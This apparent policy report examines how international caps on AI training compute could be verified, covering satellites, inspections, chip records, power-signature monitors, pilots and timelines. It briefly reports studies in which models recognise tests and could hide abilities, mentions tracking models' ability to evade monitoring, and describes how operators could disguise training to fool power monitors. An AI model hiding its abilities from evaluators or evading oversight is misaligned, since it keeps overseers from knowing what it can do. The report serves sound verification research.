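Satellite images and electricity records work better together, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Any government with satellites can photograph another country without that country's cooperation, but it needs help from the utilities, or spies, to see the utilities' electricity records. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country and, like satellites, can photograph only the outside of a building.

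The main evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts is a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the test but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and a program that could recognize half of such small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The test also provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

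The figure of 10,000 chips is a rough limit from one open analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than they disclose. But searching a whole country for a data center is harder than recognizing one in a picture, and Epoch AI warns that its own search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which is ten times Clymer's limit.

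The limit also depends on power, so the computing capacity it corresponds to will grow as chips become more efficient. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a site with 10 megawatts for computing would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents. If a later chip did twice as much work per watt, that site would hold about 24,000 and look much the same from above.

### Inspections and informants

A challenge inspection is a visit, usually at short notice, to a site where inspectors suspect a violation. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. Inspectors who enter a building can determine within hours whether it contains AI chips, while satellite images might never show this for a small site. Sensors near the building could also detect vibration and noise from its cooling equipment.

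Inspectors can confirm a suspicion by visiting a site, but there are too many small buildings to search them all. At ten sites a week, a team would need about two and a half years to visit 1,325 data centers, the high estimate for the number above 10 megawatts. It would need nearly 58 years to visit 30,000 data centers, and these are only buildings that somebody already recognizes as data centers. Searching ordinary commercial buildings as well would take far longer and intrude on many more people.

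Inspectors therefore need ways to choose where to go. According to Krawec, the IAEA compares what governments declare, what its inspectors collect, and what it learns from other sources, such as news reports and scientific articles. Its database gathers public material twice a day, and analysts check each item by hand. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a similar database for AI, since they would not need permission from any government or company. Epoch AI's catalog already does part of this work for data centers.

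Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also suggest checking customs records for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centers need, and having banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Both methods would be more useful for detecting thousands of chips than a few hundred. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring internet traffic to be of little use, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center.

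Whistleblowers could reveal sites that are too small for a satellite to recognize. People have to buy the chips, install them and write the training code, and any of these people might report the site. Wasil and colleagues recommend protecting informants and paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 the bank Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million after misusing customers' money, and the three people who had reported it later received $83 million.

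That program works in a country where employees can contact the authorities and spend the reward. A government running a secret project could prevent its staff from contacting foreign inspectors, or choose people who believe in the work. A smaller site also needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential informants as well as fainter physical signs. But an informant doesn't need to detect cooling or power use, and one person might be enough to expose a project of any size.

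### How the cap determines what inspectors must find

The cap and the length of a run determine how large a secret site has to be. The table extends the earlier chip-day calculation to longer runs, again assuming 40 percent utilization. The last column shows how long the run would take at a site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites usually reveal.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | H100s for one year | H100s for three years | Time with 10,000 H100s |
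|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 80,000 | 27,000 | 8 years |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 8,000 | 2,700 | 290 days |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 800 | 270 | 29 days |
| 10^24 | 290 | 80 | 27 | 3 days |

A developer that wanted to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need a 29-megawatt site, which satellites would usually reveal. If it spread the run over a year, it could use 8,000 chips and stay just below the rough limit for satellite detection. A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves inspectors much more room for error, since even a three-year run needs 27,000 chips. Satellites are nearly useless for enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a 100-day run needs only 290 chips, which draw about 0.3 megawatts, and a longer run needs even fewer.

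Slow runs have disadvantages. In an open race, a model that took three years to train would probably be out of date before it was finished. An agreement weakens this deterrent by holding back competitors. But a slow run also gives inspectors more time. If they had a 5 percent chance of finding a secret site each month, their chance of finding it would be about 16 percent over 100 days, 46 percent over a year and 84 percent over three years. The 5 percent figure is invented, and the real one would probably be lower for the smaller sites that slow runs allow.

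Governments could also limit how fast a site may compute, which a developer cannot evade by waiting. Koopmanschap and Barten list such limits alongside the caps on total FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and colleagues, would ban sites above 10^19 FLOP/s, the theoretical speed of about 10,000 H100s, and require a license above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. The ban would therefore start at roughly the smallest size that satellites can detect, while the license requirement would start at sites a hundred times smaller. MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters is stricter, at 16 H100-equivalents.

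Deliberate hiding would make all of these estimates worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days. They stress that their range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

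If training runs were capped at 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could combine satellite images with fairly good chip records, and a few thousand missing chips would not matter much. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants, and the records would have to account for nearly every chip. A 100-day run at that lower cap needs only 290 chips, about one in 70,000 of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

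## Does a verified limit on computing still limit capability?

Inspectors can measure how much computation went into a model, but governments worry about what the model can do. A compute cap limits capability only while the two stay closely related. A larger training run produces a better model if the methods and data stay the same, but methods and data keep improving. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable with further training or by letting it work longer on each question.

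Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Miotti and Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP per run would not have stopped any of these models.

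### Better methods and data

Researchers measure software progress by how quickly the training computation needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers often keep their training computation secret and models soon get nearly full marks on the tests used to compare them.

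Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below Epoch AI's guess, but the experiment covered only public methods, very small runs and pre-training.

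A company's private methods can be well ahead of public ones. In September 2026, the start-up Magic described a base model (one that has finished pre-training but not post-training) in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic used about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. At 40 percent utilization, 45 H100s could do that in 100 days. The run would be well below the 10^24 FLOP threshold for MIRI's proposed ban, though it would need approval under MIRI's lower threshold.

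A cap may slow software progress, because some innovations help more in larger runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Developers limited to small runs would miss part of such gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be modest over a year or so. In his hypothetical example, a company's new methods look about three times as efficient as last year's if its runs have also tripled in size, and 2.5 times as efficient if its runs have not grown.

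### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and that the amount halves every h months. After t months it takes

10^27 × (1/2)^(t/h) FLOP.

Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year means halving every 3.6 months. The table shows how long each cap would keep this capability out of reach at that rate and at both ends of Epoch AI's range.

| Software progress | Time to halve | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^24 |
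|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50× a year | 2.1 months | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |

The capability also becomes easier to hide. If the compute required fell tenfold a year, a 100-day run that needs 290,000 H100s at first would need only 10,000 after about 18 months. That is roughly the smallest site that satellites usually reveal.

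These times are probably too short for a world with a working agreement. Epoch AI's estimate comes from years when companies were racing each other and kept enlarging their training runs. A cap alone would stop the runs from growing, but only a limit on research would do much to reduce the racing.

### Is progress getting faster?

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that suggest pre-training has recently improved much faster than before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards,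 about seven times as fast.

The figures don't give a new halving time for the table, because they plot loss against release date and don't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. A LessWrong commenter thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare chips to use (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a delayed gain and may not last. It could also reflect a measurement error, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

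Even gw's explanation is a problem for a fixed cap, because it means a developer can save up improvements and release them together. The computation needed for a capability may then drop suddenly after years in which inspectors saw little change.

### Learning from a stronger model

Training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model (distillation) can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took 3 percent as much computation to train. That ratio may not hold for current models, but if it did, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could nearly match a teacher trained with 3×10^25 FLOP.

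But distillation requires an existing model to learn from, and Epoch AI points out that it does not give developers capabilities beyond those of the best model they already have. If every developer had always obeyed a cap, distillation could make models cheaper without making the best ones better. The danger comes from models trained above the cap, either before an agreement or later with special permission. MIRI's draft treaty lets companies keep running today's models, many of which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so any customer could collect their outputs and train on them.

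### Gains after pre-training

OpenAI's loss figures also show how much a developer can achieve without better pre-training. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when these models appeared.

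*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. The two models had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A compute cap that includes post-training, as MIRI's does, counts operations but doesn't measure how much each one improves the model. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the training behind early reasoning models raised scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A developer could apply a better method of this kind to a model pre-trained before the agreement. MIRI's separate limit on further training of existing models is meant to prevent this, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller runs, and reinforcement learning is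 hard to distinguish from ordinary use of a model.

A training cap does not cover computation at the time of use, so a developer can let a model spend a hundred times as long on each question without changing the training total. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in several countries assume capability comes from larger pre-training, while companies were already turning to longer reasoning at the time of use. But a developer has to repeat this extra computation for every question. A hidden project with a few hundred chips could give a few copies of its model a long time to think, but not a million copies, so limits on unmonitored chips still help.

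### Training at many small sites

A developer might also split one training run across many sites, each too small to attract attention. The main remedy is to register smaller clusters, as MIRI's 16-chip limit would, and to count sites under common control as one. If 1 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of 16, registering them would add about 12,500 sites to the inspectors' list.

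Cloud companies could help monitor the use of rented chips. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari summarizes, suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could stay below each provider's threshold by renting from several, so the providers would have to report to a common register. An agreement could also restrict research into decentralized training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions that governments might ban such research because it endangers the verification system.

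### Lowering the cap

The most direct response to software progress is to lower the cap as fast as the computation needed for dangerous capabilities falls. If that amount fell tenfold a year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 within three years and to 10^21 three years after that. If it fell twofold a year, the step from 10^24 to 10^21 would take ten years. Eight H100s could finish a run of 10^21 FLOP in less than four days, and so could about two dozen high-end gaming cards. Lowering the cap would help for a while, but at some point the rule would apply to ordinary people's computers.

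Known sites and new chips would cost more to control as more actors became able to break the rules, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. A secret cluster that was too small to matter when the agreement began could matter a few years later, even if its owner added no chips.

Governments would also have to agree on each reduction, and existing law gives little reason to expect that they would. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act allows this threshold to be changed but has no formula for changing it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. A treaty could instead lower its cap on a fixed schedule unless the parties voted to stop.

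Centralized development would not remove this problem. The joint project that Forethought describes would limit everyone outside it to 10^27 FLOP, and better software would weaken that limit in the same way. But a single project could keep its software improvements secret more easily than competing companies could.

### Counting all the computation

Aguirre's rule, which also counts the computation spent on a model's teachers and data, would close much of the gap left by distillation. It would also make records far more important, because repeating part of a training run can confirm which data a developer used but not where the data came from. A file of worked mathematics problems might have been written by human teachers, a permitted small model or a forbidden large one.

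Text from AI models is also now common on the internet. Under a literal reading of the rule, almost any new model's compute total would include the training of every large model whose output appears in its data. Negotiators would have to set a minimum amount of such text for the rule to apply, and inspectors would then have to estimate how much of a data set came from each source. Developers could commit to a record of their sources as they collected the data, which would expose later changes to the record but not a record that was false from the start.

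Even a perfect count of training operations would not limit improvements in software. A developer could report every operation honestly and still train a better model each year with the same amount of computing.

### Measuring the model instead

Pachocki proposes that developers use pre-training loss as a common measure for safety limits. Under this proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to cross a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough. A limit on loss has an advantage over a compute cap because it accounts for better algorithms or data that improve pre-training and so lower the loss.

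Testing the loss would take little computing. Inspectors could run the base model on agreed text inside the sealed facility that reruns training segments. They would also have to confirm that the developer made its product from that base model. Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare because they depend partly on how each model divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz notes.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response but objected to relying on loss alone. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 in his data but a capability score of only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that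 behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The alternative is to test finished models. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track their overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. In principle, such tests detect an improvement whatever caused it. They could also support the other checks. If a model is much better than its declared training would explain, inspectors have a reason to look for hidden computation or banned research.

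Tests also have weaknesses as evidence when a developer is dishonest. A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability, that the developer trained it to hide the ability, or that the inspectors had too little time or the wrong tools. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of a model's behavior and 36 tests of its capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake. A model that recognizes a test could hide its abilities, though this finding is not evidence that these models did.

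Testing a finished model also comes late, because by the time it fails a test, its weights exist and someone could steal them. Inspectors could test checkpoints during the run, but they would need repeated access to the developer's most valuable secret. They could not apply any of these tests to a model they didn't know about, so a limit on chips remains the main protection against hidden projects.

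### Could anyone verify a ban on research?

If software progress makes the cap less effective, governments could try to slow the research that drives that progress, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Scher, who helped write that draft, examines how governments might check compliance but does not decide which research they should ban.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Even perfect enforcement of MIRI's 16-chip limit would allow such work.

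Larger experiments are easier to detect. People in the industry report that many ideas work well in small tests and then fail in large runs, so researchers need more chips to find out which ideas are worth using. Restrictions would therefore do more to stop developers from confirming and combining new ideas than to stop anyone from having them.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which he says are not ready or may prove undesirable. The best choice depends on who might break the rules:

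- **Known AI companies** could have permanent auditors, like the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read all their code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the system.
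- **Secret government projects** would require search warrants as well as the informants and intelligence work that help to find small hidden data centers. A research group may have even less equipment to find.
- **Independent researchers** would probably make slow progress. Some might publish their results out of conviction, so inspectors could find them by reading public research.

Inspectors would have to examine data as well as algorithms. Patel and Han attribute about three times as much efficiency gain to improvements in data as to improvements in models, and a company could present much of its data work as ordinary cleaning and selection. Scher's measures include reviews of training data, but somebody would have to define which improvements are forbidden. The same is true of research that reduces the computing needed to run models, since some of it also reduces the computing needed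 to train them.

A ban could have a large effect even if inspectors missed many violations, because most companies and investors avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If software progress slowed in proportion, the computation needed for a capability would halve every 3 to 30 years instead of every 3.6 months. This assumption is crude, since the few researchers who continued might be unusually able or work for a government. But the calculation shows why a cap with research restrictions could last for decades, while a cap alone might last only a few years.

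### When AI systems do the research

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors could then no longer rely on people with the necessary skills being scarce. Anyone with the weights of a capable research model can copy it, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware, where inspectors would have little chance of finding them.

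At declared data centers, however, inspectors could watch AI systems doing research much more closely than human researchers, with fewer legal and moral objections. They could search what the models read and write for banned research, or allow chips to run only approved models. This would be a new burden for inspectors, because checking for training runs would not be enough. An AI system that designs algorithms mostly does inference, so a site could pass a check that it was not training anything while its models worked out how to evade next year's cap. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on.

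Automated research would also leave less time. If it doubled the pace of software progress, the computation needed for a capability would halve every 1.8 months, and would fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP in 18 months instead of three years. People disagree about how much AI has already contributed. METR's assessment of Anthropic noted faster progress there, which many people attribute to AI coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead be getting the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

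Scher's list also includes measures to stop anyone from developing or spreading AI systems that can do AI research. Governments would have to adopt these measures early, because inspectors cannot recall the copies of such a system once its weights are public. A cap on new training runs does not stop people from using those copies.

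## How much of this works today, and how long would the rest take?

Governments could now start inspecting data centers, reading cloud companies' records and metering electricity. A treaty between rivals would depend most on tools that do not yet exist in usable form, such as chips that count their own operations and methods for proving how a developer trained a model.

Ansari reached this conclusion in April 2026 after rating 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "deployable" mechanism already exists as a product or a working prototype. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings are Ansari's judgment of published work, so secret projects at chipmakers or intelligence agencies could be further along. The table also marks the six mechanisms that Ansari considers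 the core of a treaty and adds newer evidence where available.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Core of a treaty | Newer evidence, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable | | |
| Classifying workloads as training or other work | Deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it cheats | | Good results against most disguises, on eight chips at most |
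| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | | |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for recognizing AI work | | First measured false-alarm rates, from single chips and simulations |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Yes | |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | | Nvidia reportedly considers it feasible |
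| Chip registry | Near-term | | |
| Attesting workloads in a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D | | Still unsuited to large training runs |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Yes | Exact repetition works for inference but is untested for training |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Yes | |
| Remote attestation and licensing | Near-term on commercial chips; requires R&D against states | | |
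| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | | |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Yes | |
| Refusing service to cloud customers | Deployable | | |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | | |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D | Yes | |
| Remote disabling of chips | Requires R&D; politically speculative | | |
| Export controls | Deployable | | |
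| Licenses for training runs | Deployable as paperwork; requires R&D if chips enforce them | | |
| Control of chip factories and their equipment | Deployable in part; otherwise near-term | Yes | |

Four of the six core mechanisms require R&D. Ordinary physical inspection is ready, but Brundage and colleagues, cited by Ansari, think the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. Those audits would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware.

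Ansari's list leaves out network taps. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers them likely to be viable on the cables that leave a data center, at an upfront cost of less than 0.01 percent of the data center's own cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Inspectors would probably have to introduce taps in phases on the busier cables inside.

### Experiments on hidden training

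When Ansari wrote, nobody had systematically tested whether a developer could disguise training as other work. Four studies have since done so.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. From 1,404 recorded runs on nine kinds of chip, they built a classifier that recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. The hardest disguises to detect assumed a cheater who had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy found nothing suspicious. Against new tricks of this kind, the improved classifier succeeded 43 to 87 percent of the time. When several chips trained together, it detected at least 99.6 percent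 of runs. The method works only if the chip's owner can't falsify the readings, which today's chips don't guarantee.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. Their classifier could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The most effective mixed a lot of inference with a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model, and the classifier at first detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time. After they added a rule based on the brief drop in power when the weights change, detection rose to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

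Both studies needed examples of training to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that needs recordings only of the work an operator has declared, and treats anything different as suspicious. The test used one H200 GPU and a very small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, some only five seconds long, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to look for patterns across many chips.

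Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor. An operator could secretly train while inspectors were recording its normal work, so that training would later look normal. In one test, adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work completely hid one kind of disguised training, and there was no sign that the monitor had stopped working.

Inspectors may not be able to put a probe on every chip, but they could measure the power use of a whole data center. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this. During training, power rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. From five minutes of readings, the paper's method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step,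 avoided detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way.

In small experiments, that disguise also meant the developer needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model. If the same were true of large runs, hiding a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP at a site with 100,000 H100s would take at least 56 percent of the site's chip time instead of 29 percent, and at 267 percent more computation the site would be too small.

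No one has yet tested these figures in a real data center. The simulations also gave at least 90 percent of the AI computing power to one main run, and a small forbidden run among permitted work would be harder to notice. Because none of the four methods can distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, they suit a complete pause better than a cap.

### Pilots

Two companies are trying to combine such tools into working systems. One is Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, whose *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a recomputation pilot on a rack of H200s. Network taps record the traffic, and DiFR, the statistical test described earlier, checks whether the declared model could have produced the outputs. Amodo has announced no results from the pilot. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been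 wiped.

The start-up Lucid Computing is testing its equipment on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists three things the system should verify: where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they are running. It works as follows:

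1. A small added computer starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs its power readings.
2. The server's processors attest which software and model they have loaded.
3. A programmable network card limits the traffic and keeps measurements of it, but not its contents.
4. A separate device compares all this evidence with the operator's signed description of the job and issues a receipt.

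The institute's own team of attackers will try forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering. Lucid will not see their plans in advance, and the two sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

The 18-month project has some measurable targets, including estimating computation from power use to within 10 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10 percent error over 100 days could leave a million chip-days undetected, enough for a run of about 3.5×10^25 FLOP. That accuracy would be adequate for a cap of 10^26 FLOP but not for one of 10^25.

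Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000. It cites Amodo's review of the field, which found good progress on recomputation algorithms but little on putting them to use. Work on securing the trusted servers, installing taps and auditing sites was behind schedule, and nobody had begun to attack a complete recomputation system.

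A way to prove which model is running may arrive early because AI companies have their own reasons to want it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says this already looks feasible and commercially useful. It would help a company notice if an insider had tampered with its model. Anthropic has promised a prototype. Research on proving how much computation went into training is less developed.

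### Years of work, and how many remain

New chip features would take the longest. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use 4 years after that. If work began in December 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Even then, old chips would remain a problem. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier, chips without the new feature would make up less than 3 percent of it four years after chips with the feature go on sale. But the old chips would include every surviving chip made before the change, and today's stock alone could carry out hundreds of 10^26 FLOP training runs at once, each lasting 100 days.

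Chipmaking may also spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to require the feature in every new chip. Ansari expects this opportunity to close between about 2032 and 2036, so a late start could miss it.

Equipment that works with existing chips should be quicker. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that inspectors could verify compliance with rules on data centers "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort. In one of its schemes, which requires no new AI chips, governments would install simple verification devices in data centers and build a shared, mutually inspected data center for confidential checks. But "a few years" is vague, and it counts from the start of that serious effort. The estimate was published in July 2025, and the pilots of late 2026 still cover only a rack or two.

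More money and staff could speed up this work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* attributes part of the delay to a shortage of people and the lack of a shared plan. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

Both estimates look slow compared with current forecasts of AI progress. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. On that timeline, new chip features would come at least five years too late, and even the data center equipment might not be ready. If such AI arrives three years later than forecast, the equipment could be ready in time, but the chips still would not be.

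An agreement made soon would have to start with the tools that already work, and probably with a simple rule. Inspectors can count chips, watch doors and read power meters while engineers build the other tools. A pause would give the engineers more time. AI might also speed up their work, though it would help less with making and installing millions of chips.

### What regulators can check now

Existing laws use compute thresholds, but regulators have to rely on developers' own figures. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26 for frontier models. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to confirm reported totals or discover unreported runs.

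Cloud companies' records would allow a rough check. If a customer had rented H100s for 2.9 million chip-days, the regulator would know that the customer could have performed at most about 2.5×10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers with them. The records would not show how much of that was training. And many of the largest developers have their own data centers, where no outside company keeps such records.

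Outside auditors are about to get some access to American developers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to deadlines, according to a December 4 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and a board committee should meet by then to review compliance.

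The announced controls concern how models behave, for example whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The announcement does not require auditors to measure training runs. The companies could let their auditors measure them, but the accord is voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

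The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also face reviews by "independent verification organizations". The Commerce Department would license these organizations and could revoke a license if, for example, new technology made an organization's methods obsolete.

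These organizations would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, which is a different task from confirming how much computation it used. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less, but the bill would let the Commerce Department only raise the threshold.

### Tracking exported chips

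The Chip Security Act deals with chip smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate that exported AI chips have some mechanism for revealing illegal diversion. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits where the chips are installed. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

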